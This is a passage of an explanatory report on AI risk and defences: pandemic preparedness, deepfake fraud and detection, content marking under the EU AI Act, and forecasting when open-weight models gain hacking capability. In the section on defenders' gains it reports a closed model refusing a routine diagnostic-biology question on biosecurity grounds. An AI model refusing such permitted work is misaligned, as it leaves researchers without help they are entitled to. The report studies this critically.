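P is a person's chance of infection in a shared room. I is the number of infectious people there, q is how fast each gives off infectious doses, p is how much air a person breathes per hour, t is the time spent in the room, and Q is how much clean air enters per hour. Filters and ultraviolet lamps have roughly the same effect as raising Q. If the chance of infection is 20%, doubling Q lowers it to about 11%, and doubling Q again lowers it to about 5%.

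The equation is based on evenly mixed air, so it understates the risk of talking face to face with an infected person. Filters also have to run all day, and schools often turn off noisy ones. Two filters at $250 each would cost $20 per pupil in a class of 25, before electricity and replacement parts. That is cheap for one school, but equipping all of a country's schools would take a large sum, and much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

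A newer type of lamp produces far-UVC, ultraviolet light that inactivates microbes but barely penetrates human skin or eyes. These lamps could clean the air in an occupied room more quietly than a large filter. They produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs, so a poorly ventilated room may need fewer lamps or a way to remove the ozone. Few studies have measured how many infections the lamps prevent in ordinary buildings.

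Governments can also stockpile reusable respirators, which are tight-fitting masks with replaceable filters. They cost tens of dollars each and can protect a nurse or a power-station worker on the first day of an outbreak. Factories can't make millions of them in a week, so somebody has to buy them years ahead.

### Faster vaccines and treatments

In January 2020, Moderna settled on a design for its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received it nine weeks later. No Western country authorised a COVID-19 vaccine until December, when Britain approved the one made by Pfizer and BioNTech. AI that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of almost eleven months, although a better design might be less likely to fail in trials.

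Most of the time it took to develop COVID-19 vaccines went on testing, manufacturing and regulatory review. Governments shortened these steps by funding them heavily, including more than $10 billion through the US programme Operation Warp Speed, partly to build up production before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations now leads an effort to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a new threat, which in 2020 would have meant April.

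Reaching this target would require developers to test prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance, and to keep factories and trial sites ready. Even then, people would have to slow an outbreak by other means until the vaccine was available. An outbreak that doubled every four days would otherwise double 25 times in that period, turning a single infection into more than 33 million.

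Existing medicines can reach patients sooner than new ones. In March 2020 British researchers began RECOVERY, a large trial of several treatments in ordinary hospitals. Within three months they found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors could prescribe it immediately because it was already available. Gronvall argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate pandemics.

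### What defenders gain from biological AI

The tools that worry biosecurity specialists are also useful to people developing treatments. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, work that could lead to new treatments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and reduced the cost of the ingredients for a test protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. If such savings carried over to useful proteins, they could make some medicines and diagnostic tests cheaper.

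Open access also helps defenders study weaknesses. Wittmann and colleagues used openly available design tools to expose the gap in screening. They might have obtained restricted tools through a vetting process, but a small screening company in India or Brazil would have found that harder.

Safeguards on closed models can obstruct this work. In an informal test, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) asked models a question about preparing patient samples for metagenomic diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, and an expert scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, compared with 75% for the older closed model Claude Opus 5. One question and one judge can't establish how often such refusals happen, but outbreak detection relies on this kind of work.

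Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to expand biosecurity solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats. Established laboratories probably gain more from a given tool than a lone novice, because they have trained staff, equipment and legal access to materials. But they still have to run trials and manufacture whatever they design, so in the first weeks of an outbreak, respirators already stocked in hospitals may save more lives than a promising new drug that has only been designed on a computer.

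## Fraud, impersonation and synthetic media

Fraudsters can use AI to steal money without a laboratory or a software flaw. Anyone can download programs that copy a voice from a short recording or generate a video of a person saying things they never said. A recording or image that AI has made or altered in this way is called a deepfake. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, and the employee sent the fraudsters about $25 million.

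Defenders can look for signs of AI in a recording (detection), attach information about its origin (provenance), or change procedures so that a familiar face or voice is no longer enough to move money (verification). Freely available generators weaken detection and provenance much more than verification.

### What the loss figures cover

The FBI received more than a million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with total losses of $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The FBI's annual report had a section on AI for the first time. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of nearly $893 million, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment scams made up most of the AI-related losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports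 that the FBI confirmed AI's role in $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to such scams.

The true figure could well be higher, as the FBI acknowledges. Someone who fell for a cloned voice may still believe it was real, and many victims never file a complaint. But some of the frauds reported as involving AI might have succeeded without it. The category also combines voice clones with fake social media profiles and forged identity documents, so the figure doesn't isolate losses from deepfakes. And 2025 is the first year with such a count, so there are no earlier counts to show a trend.

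### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar generators

Developers train a detector on examples of real and fake media, and it learns whatever separates the two in that collection. This might be a faint seam around a swapped face, or an incidental difference such as the fakes having a lower resolution. A new generator leaves different traces, and its fakes may lack the incidental difference, so the detector may miss them.

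In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on real-life material. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as suspicious in 2024 on social media or a free checking site, then ran three open-source detectors for each medium. The scores below are AUCs, which give the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

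| Medium | Average AUC on the detectors' original tests | Average AUC on the 2024 material | Accuracy of the best commercial detector on the 2024 material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though the scores they list for the three video detectors give a fall of about 41%. The result for commercial audio detectors is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help decide which of the harder recordings were fake. Background music, which any fraudster can add, lowered the accuracy of the audio detectors by about 18%, even after further training.

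Newer generators have made fakes harder to detect. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Their AUCs were 0.76 to 0.94 on a recent set of similar fakes, but only 0.44 to 0.70 on speeches and interviews that seven new video generators had created from scratch.

People also did badly, recognising 52.6% of the fakes in muted five-second clips and wrongly calling 24% of the real videos fake. When LTX 2.3, a freely available generator, animated a still image from a real video, people called the result fake 25% of the time, about the same rate as for real videos. But some detectors had AUCs of 0.80 or more on these same clips, so they were using traces that people couldn't see.

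### Can retraining keep up?

Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector on videos from a single open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data, which is the best evidence that detection can keep pace. But its AUC on a fourth commercial generator, Kling 3.0, stayed at about 0.70. Retraining on a different open-source generator barely changed the average AUC, and retraining on a third lowered it. A company that retrains its detector therefore can't assume the detector will work on the next generator fraudsters use.

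Open-weight generators help defenders, who can use them to produce as many training examples as they like. The commercial videos in this study came with terms that forbid training on them. But fraudsters can download a public detector and adjust a fake until it passes.

Optimists propose better training methods or constant updates. *UniGADD* (2026) describes an image detector that stayed accurate on images from generators left out of its training. This is encouraging, but an existing generator is an easier test than one that nobody has built yet. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) presents a system that its developers keep updating, much as antivirus companies update their software.

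*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that some of the difficulty is permanent. Voices, microphones, phone networks and generators combine in more ways than any training set can cover, though more data can reduce that problem. But as synthetic speech improves and phone lines blur the remaining differences, some fake and real recordings will become statistically alike, and no amount of data will separate them. The LTX result suggests that video had not reached that point in 2026, at least for clean clips.

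### One million phone calls

Even a very good detector struggles when fraud is rare. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 95% of the frauds with false alarms on 1% of the honest calls. It flags 95 frauds and 9,999 honest calls. The chance that a flagged call is fraudulent is:

P(fraud | alarm) = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of calls that are fraudulent (0.0001), s is the share of frauds the detector catches (0.95), and f is the share of honest calls it flags (0.01). With these values, 0.94% of alarms are real frauds, or about one in 106. Catching every fraud would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the bank would need a detector that flags only about one honest call in 10,500.

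Existing detectors are probably much less accurate than even the hypothetical one. The best commercial audio detector in Chandra and colleagues' test caught 84% of the fakes, and its published scores imply that it also flagged roughly 7% of the genuine recordings. At that rate, the bank would wrongly flag about 70,000 callers. Ordinary calls might be easier to judge, since the test used recordings that someone had already doubted.

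### Checking the request instead of the voice

When the detector raises an alarm, staff still have to check whether the caller is genuine. The bank could skip the detector and make that check whenever a caller asks for something risky, such as a payment to a new account. Staff would hang up and ring the customer on the number already in the bank's records, so the quality of the fake voice wouldn't matter. Suppose 2,000 of the million calls involve a risky request, including all 100 frauds. If staff do the check properly for 95% of the frauds, they stop 95, the same number as with the detector, but make 2,000 checks instead of 10,094.

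The detector is also more useful on this smaller group. Among the 2,000 risky calls, it would flag 95 frauds and only 19 honest callers, so 83% of its alarms would be right. The bank could send the flagged calls to its most experienced staff and still ring everybody back.

A company can require a second approver for large payments. This works best if the approver uses a separate channel to contact the person who supposedly made the request. An approver who just joins the same fake video call as the first adds little protection.

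A bank can have customers log in with a device-bound key, such as a passkey. The customer's phone or security token stores a secret key that never leaves it. When the customer logs in, the bank sends a random number, the device signs it with the key, and the bank checks the signature. The device will sign only for the bank's real website, and the customer has no password or code to read out to a caller. The system is weakest when a customer needs to replace a lost device, because a cloned voice can fool a help desk that registers a new phone for anyone who sounds like the customer.

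Each of these checks makes honest customers wait longer, and a criminal who has hijacked the customer's phone number can answer the call back. Payment rules can add protection with little effort from the customer. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name a payer enters matches the name on the receiving account. British banks have had to reimburse most victims of such payment fraud, up to £85,000, since October 2024, which gives them a reason to pay for better checks.

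These procedures mainly address impersonation of someone the victim already knows, as in business email compromise, where a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. Business email compromise cost about $3 billion in 2025, according to ASIS International. Investment scams cost nearly three times as much, and calling back is little use against them because the victim wants to pay and has only the fraudster's number. The FBI's Operation Level Up instead looks for people in the middle of such a scam and warns them, which does not depend on spotting a deepfake. HSToday reports that the operation has notified more than 8,000 victims since 2024 and, by the FBI's own estimate, reduced losses by over $500 million.

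### Signed records and watermarks

C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from. A camera or editing program calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, adds details such as the device and any edits, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. In 2025 Nikon withdrew its signing certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it had not taken.

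Copies of a picture often lose the signed record. A screenshot is a new file without the signature, and many websites and messaging services strip this data when users upload a picture.

A watermark survives copying better than metadata attached to the file because it is part of the picture or sound. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to pixels or audio that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. These changes usually survive compression and light cropping, though heavy editing can remove them. Detecting the watermark is good evidence that a generator using SynthID made or altered the content, but its absence proves very little because most other generators don't add one.

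Fraudsters can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output. The original code for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, added an invisible watermark that users could switch off by deleting one line. Developers can train a watermark into the weights, but further training can remove it, just as it removes refusals. Marks therefore identify synthetic media mostly from people who aren't trying to hide it. They could also help fraudsters if people come to assume that unmarked media is real.

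Adoption has been patchy. Leica sold the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in 2023. Sony, Canon and Nikon followed on some models, and Google added it to its Pixel 10 phone in 2025. TikTok, LinkedIn, YouTube and Meta announced that they would use C2PA data to label some content. But when The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told users that the video was not real, in a notice in its description.

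### Marking duties in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) reports that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Companies must also provide a way to detect the marks, although Paul, Weiss notes that they have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, someone with a suspicious video may have to try several tools.

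The EU AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to label the deepfakes they publish, and automated telephone services to identify themselves as AI at the start of a call. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*. The labelling rule presumably applies to full-time fraudsters too, but they are unlikely to comply.

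The EU AI Act's marking and labelling rules have their widest gaps where open weights matter most. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a complete open-source system must mark its output, while someone who publishes only a model is only encouraged to build marking in. The Act doesn't require private individuals to label deepfakes they post for purely personal reasons. Nor does it require platforms to mark content they only pass on for others, though the Commission urges them to preserve existing marks.

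A voluntary code sets out the practical details. Signatories should generally use several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), so that a watermark might survive when a website strips the signed record. The European Commission reports that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image generators.

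Since September 2025, China has required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content, and platforms must check uploads for the marks. A 2025 amendment to California law is due to require large platforms to display data on where content came from, starting in 2027. From 2028, it is due to require camera makers to give users the option of recording that data on new devices.

### Should trust move to verified sources?

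The case for relying on verified channels is already strong for payments. A bank knows its customers before any call and can contact them independently, so it gains little from judging whether a voice sounds human. Detecting synthetic media is more useful as an extra warning, especially for investment adverts with fake celebrities, because platforms have to sort through huge numbers of videos from strangers.

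Recordings of public events are harder to authenticate. Much important footage comes from bystanders, and a witness to police violence may have good reason not to sign a video. If people believed only signed recordings, they would dismiss some genuine ones, and officials could more easily deny what they had done.

Even there, knowing where an item came from is often more useful than examining its pixels. Chandra and colleagues decided which items in their collection were fake partly by tracing the original recordings and consulting professional fact-checkers. A second person who rechecked a sample disagreed with the first on fewer than 10% of the items. Journalists can check an important video this way, but a bank clerk with a caller on the line doesn't have time.

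## Forecasting when a capability will be widely available

A bank can start ringing customers back within weeks, but a hospital may need more than a year to install a software fix. To decide when to start preparing, both need an estimate of when attackers will be able to download a model with a given capability. A forecaster can give a range of dates, though not the exact day, and explain how they arrived at it.

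### From a test result to a range of dates

The first step is to define the capability by a test that a model can pass or fail, such as "builds complete exploits in at least 10% of attempts on a fixed set of Chrome flaws". If the definition is as vague as "good at hacking", people could disagree about whether an open-weight model has caught up.

The test also has to closely match the harm defenders worry about. In July 2026, SC Media reported that GLM-5.2 had scored 39% at detecting a common type of website flaw, slightly above the best Claude model's 37%. But Drew Dennison of Semgrep, which ran the test, said no open-weight model was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. A forecaster relying on the detection test would have concluded that attackers already had the capability they needed.

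The second step is to assign a date to the first closed model that passes. The right date can be unclear because a developer may have a capable model for some time before announcing it. The forecaster should generally use the release date, since most published lags are measured from one release to another. For Mythos Preview that is 7 April, when the first defenders got access.

Third, the forecaster assigns probabilities to different possible lags, meaning how long open-weight models will take to catch up. Published lags for hacking are mostly 4 to 7 months. That range shows how much results differ between tests, and the next lag could easily fall outside it.

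The last two steps are to adjust for release policy and running cost, and to state the resulting range.

### A capability first seen in December 2026

Suppose a closed model first passes the chosen test on 15 December 2026. Adding 4 to 7 months gives 15 April to 15 July 2027. A forecaster who thinks this range is more likely than not, but takes the exceptions seriously, might choose these probabilities:

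| Lag | Probability | When an open-weight model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 months | 15% | Before mid-April 2027 |
| 4 to 7 months | 55% | Mid-April to mid-July 2027 |
| 7 to 12 months | 20% | Mid-July to mid-December 2027 |
| Over 12 months | 10% | After mid-December 2027 |

The percentages are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. If the probability is spread evenly within each row, there is a 50% chance that the capability will be public by about mid-June 2027, a 70% chance by mid-July and a 90% chance by mid-December.

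Release policy changes these dates only slightly if developers behave as they did in 2026. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company missed its announced date before publishing them on 28 August. American policy gives little reason to expect longer delays, since the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

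Running cost matters more, and how long it delays an attacker depends on their budget. If the new capability costs $1,000 per use, about what Ament and colleagues paid to attack each Firefox version, a criminal group could afford it immediately. Someone with $100 would have to wait another 20 months, until about February 2029, if the price fell by 75% each year.

### If leading developers withhold their weights

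One developer's decision to withhold a model may give defenders very little extra time. On AISI's short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was only a month further behind the closed frontier than Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, the public would still have had a model nearly as good at those tasks. The gap between the two models was larger on the 32-step simulated attack, where DeepSeek's model did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was itself below the frontier.

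Suppose instead that all the leading open-weight developers withhold their weights, and that weaker developers need six more months to catch up. The central range then moves to between mid-October 2027 and mid-January 2028. A forecaster who doesn't know whether this will happen can combine the two scenarios:

P(t) = (1 − w) × F(t) + w × F(t − d)

If developers release as usual, the capability has a 70% chance of being public by mid-July 2027 and a 90% chance by mid-December. If there is a 50% chance that they withhold it, and withholding adds a six-month delay, those chances fall to 37% and 71%. The date by which public access is as likely as not moves from June to October.

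The six-month figure is a guess and the weakest part of this calculation. The wait could last years if outsiders had to train such a model themselves, or it could end any day if someone stole the model.

Some defenders should start installing fixes at once in both scenarios. A hospital that takes 491 days to install a fix would finish in April 2028 if it started on the day the closed model passed. Attackers would probably have the capability by then even if developers withheld their weights.

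### Three ways to estimate the date

The example extrapolates from past gaps between open-weight and closed models. A forecaster can also calculate when the cost of a capability will fall below an attacker's budget, or treat early test results as a warning.

| Method | Inputs | Main error | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating benchmark gaps | Dated scores for open-weight and closed models on the same tests | The tests may not represent the capability that matters | Forecasts of up to a year or so, while developers keep publishing weights |
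| Comparing cost with a budget | Current training or running cost, how fast it falls, and the attacker's budget | An error in the rate of decline grows every year, and a public release makes the training cost irrelevant | Forecasts over several years, especially if developers withhold weights |
| Using early evaluations as warnings | Results for new closed models and a threshold set in advance | The tests may be too easy to reveal a jump in ability | Deciding when to start preparing |

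Benchmarks can make the gap between open and closed models look shorter or longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* found the same trend on public and private tests, but the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the 4 to 7 months in the example, the true lag would be close to 8 to 14 months. Benchmarks can also overstate the gap, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky result, and closed models get more chances at one when evaluators test more of them, as they usually do. The gap also looks too long when an open-weight model is tested through a hosting company that runs it badly.

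The amount of computing allowed in a test can matter more than the lag itself. The safety company Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task takes a human expert if a model can complete it half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by about the same 5.7 months. But GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed OpenAI model, went from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. At Lyptus's rate of progress, that is an improvement of about ten months:

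log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10

A patient attacker with a cheap open-weight model might therefore do better than a test with a small budget suggests.

Old benchmarks are also a poor basis for long projections. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set of benchmarks can't fairly compare all past models. Once the best models score near the maximum, the gap on that test shrinks even if it is growing on harder work.

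The second method inverts the usual cost formula:

t = ln(C / B) / ln(r)

If a capability costs C today and its cost falls by a factor of r each year, an attacker with budget B will be able to afford it in t = log(C/B) / log(r) years. The wait from $1,000 to $100 is 3.3 years if costs halve annually, 1.7 years if they fall to a quarter, and one year if they fall to a tenth, so the forecast depends heavily on the estimate of r. Forecasting from training costs is harder still. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance on the task it was trained for, which improves continuously, from its real-world capabilities, which may appear abruptly. The formula estimates when a given level of performance will become affordable, but the forecaster still has to guess which capabilities come with it.

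Developers already set capability thresholds above which a model may need more testing or stronger safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes for hacking. Defenders could also start preparing when an early evaluation shows that a model has crossed one of these thresholds, although the result doesn't give a date for public access.

Mythos Preview shows how such a warning can fail. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why some people thought the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some evaluators had tested an early, weaker version, and many benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. Harder tests of exploit-building then showed a large difference. A useful warning system therefore needs tests that the best current models still mostly fail.

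### Why a threshold can be crossed suddenly

Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, relating a model's score on that test to its general capability index:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the model's index value, m is the index value at which a model scores 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. On a hypothetical test with m = 150 and k = 0.5, a model at 146 scores 12% and a model at 154 scores 88%. That eight-point difference equals the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, so open-weight models could go from mostly failing such a test to mostly passing it in the time it takes to close a gap of that size.

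A small improvement per step can also greatly raise a model's chance of completing an attack with many steps. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, it finishes the whole attack only 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 52% of the time. A chart of the average score per step would show a modest improvement, although the model had become far more dangerous.

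Anyone tracking only CyberGym would have missed most of the change between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced two months apart. By Z.ai's own figures, the score for finding flaws on CyberGym rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. The ExploitBench score more than doubled, from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the number of ExploitGym tasks completed in six hours rose from 39 to 130.

The cost method would not have predicted it either. Both models share a base model, so a forecaster waiting for Z.ai to afford a larger one would have had no warning.

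### What people predicted after Mythos Preview

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have similar models in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August, more than three months before that period began. By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had written that similarly capable models "have now arrived".

Anthropic's forecast was clearly too slow if it is judged by when the first open-weight rival appeared. But Anthropic had said "many other companies", and one or two rivals are not many, so the forecast could still turn out to be right on that reading. This ambiguity shows why forecasters should specify the test and the number of companies in advance.

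R&D World reports that in May, Lee Klarich, the chief technology officer of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave defenders three to five months before AI-driven exploits would "start to become the new norm". His forecast placed that change between August and October. GLM-5.3 was released during that period, and Dream recorded PHP2Shell break-ins from 23 October, near the end of it.

The forecast's timing was therefore good, but Klarich had predicted a change in how attackers work, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Dream found AI tools among the PHP2Shell attackers' files but did not establish what the AI had done. According to Axios, Dream had also reported in August that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack fits Klarich's warning but happened before anyone could download GLM-5.3. These few cases don't show that such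 attacks have become the norm, and Klarich's company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against them.

Vaguer forecasts are harder to prove wrong. The Five Eyes agencies said that models with advanced hacking abilities were "months away" from being publicly available, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*. The forecast was correct, but a release at almost any time in the following year would have made it so. Srinivas Mukkamala, head of the security company Securin, told SC Media that frontier capabilities reach open-weight models in "a few weeks", but GLM-5.3 took 20 weeks to approach Mythos Preview on the Chrome test.

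A simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than most of these forecasts. Adding Lyptus's 5.7-month lag to 7 April gives late September, one month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Adjusting for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend might have made the forecast worse. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone who expected open-weight models to stay on the old trend would have added those seven months and predicted late April 2027. That assumption was sensible, but the jump did not lengthen the lag, at least on the Chrome test.

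### Under five months, or six to seven?

GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Mythos Preview's release. Barry found a longer gap of 6 to 7 months on Epoch's hacking index, but the two figures may have different end dates. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write that the best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from that day gives late March to late April, which includes the release of Mythos Preview. The two figures would then agree, because the longer one also counts the nearly two months after GLM-5.3 came out.

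Counting the 6 to 7 months back from GLM-5.3's own release leads to closed models from late January or February. GLM-5.3 would then match Mythos Preview on the Chrome test but not on the index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, including simulated attacks on whole networks. This is also plausible, since Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3's results on complete attacks followed a progression that Irregular had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The shorter lag is the relevant one for defenders worried about browser exploits, but those worried about AI carrying out a whole attack may have had somewhat longer to prepare.

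### Why two cases are not a track record

Suppose Klarich's forecast counts as right and Anthropic's as wrong. A good forecaster who is right 80% of the time would get exactly one of two forecasts right 32% of the time, and a poor one who is right half the time would do so 50% of the time. One right forecast out of two therefore barely helps to distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one. Getting 16 of 20 right, however, would be 47 times as likely for the good forecaster as for the poor one.

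Even that comparison is generous, because the forecasts were not independent. Both depended heavily on when one Chinese company, Z.ai, would publish one model, GLM-5.3. If Z.ai had withheld it, Anthropic's forecast might have looked much better and Klarich's worse, although neither forecaster would have shown any more or less skill. Neither gave a probability, so we can't check whether they were too confident.

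A proper track record for these forecasts would require each one to name a test, a date and a probability, and to be published before the result is known. Open-weight developers might produce a few suitable cases a year, so collecting 20 would take several years. Until then, defenders have little reason to trust anyone's narrow range of dates, and those who need a long time to prepare should plan for the early end of a wide range.

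## Forecasting harm and the effect of safeguards

Knowing exactly when attackers could download a new capability is not enough to predict how much damage they would do with it. The damage also depends on how many people try to misuse the capability, how often they succeed, how much harm each success causes and how defenders respond. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a model's capabilities as a source of risk, not as the risk itself.

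Two computer worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) from 2017 show how much damage can vary when attackers have the same capability. In April of that year, hackers leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry happened to contain a kill switch, which halted it after seven hours. With modest changes to their code, such worms could have caused around $100 billion of damage. A forecaster who predicted the date of the leak exactly could therefore still have been wrong about the damage by a factor of 100.

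A forecast of harm also has to define the event and the period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the chance of one conversation with an AI system causing harm may be tiny, while the chance that at least one conversation does so during a year is much higher. If one request in a billion leads to a serious attack and people make 500 million requests a year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 39%.

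### Asking experts about an epidemic

One way to estimate harm is to ask people who know the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for biological weapons in a prominent 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

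The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They repeated the estimate for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, and for some of these with safeguards added. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

| What the experts assumed | Median chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
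|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

On these figures, the safeguards remove almost 90% of the increase in risk that the experts expected from widespread influenza-making skills. But the safeguards on AI models included a requirement that frontier models be closed, so the 0.4% forecast doesn't apply once anyone can download a model with the capability. DNA screening would still work, though presumably it would reduce the risk by less on its own.

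The medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. In a later survey by the same institute, the middle half of the forecasters put the chance of a similar outbreak between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range.

### What conditional forecasts show about cause

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing assuming another is true, but it doesn't show that the second causes the first. A model that passes the virology test may also be a sign that AI is advancing quickly in general, and the other advances could be what raises the risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

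Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and the chance of an epidemic is 2% with fast progress and 0.5% with slow progress, whether or not a model passes the test. Suppose also that a model passes in 80% of the fast cases and 20% of the slow ones. The chance of an epidemic is then 1.7% if a model passes and 0.8% if none does. The risk is about twice as high when a model passes, even though the skill measured by the test has no effect on it, so a rule that kept that skill out of models would not prevent any epidemics.

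The estimate for safeguards has the same problem. A government that makes DNA screening compulsory may also spend more on hospitals and vaccines, so experts who imagine such a country may credit screening with some of the benefit of that spending. They could also underestimate the effect of screening if governments pass such laws only after a frightening near miss.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, contains a real example. The median expert predicted that the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 would be $25 billion if AI progress was slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it was rapid. Progress made in 2029 can't cause losses in 2026. Part of the $6 billion gap may come from faster progress during 2026, but some of it probably reflects what experts would infer about the world in 2026 if they knew that progress by 2030 would be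 rapid.

To estimate a safeguard's effect, forecasters need to ask what would happen if somebody introduced it and everything else started out the same. Jackson and colleagues point to causal methods developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separate the effect of changing something from what we learn by observing it. Somebody must still decide which factors cause which, and experts may disagree about that too.

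Conditional forecasts help identify which developments would worry experts most. They also let the institute check whether experts change their minds when a condition comes true, and this one came true almost immediately.

### How the experts' predictions turned out

Most participants in the 2025 study thought that AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, within months of the survey, and found that it already matched that team on the virology test, at least five years earlier than the median forecast. The institute thinks that AI had probably also passed another of the 13 thresholds, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

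For their report on worms, Halstead and Righetti worked with the institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build "elite exploits", which spread without the victim doing anything and give an attacker extensive control of widely used software. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti think both dates look too late now that Mythos Preview has been announced, though nobody seems to have run the study that would settle the question.

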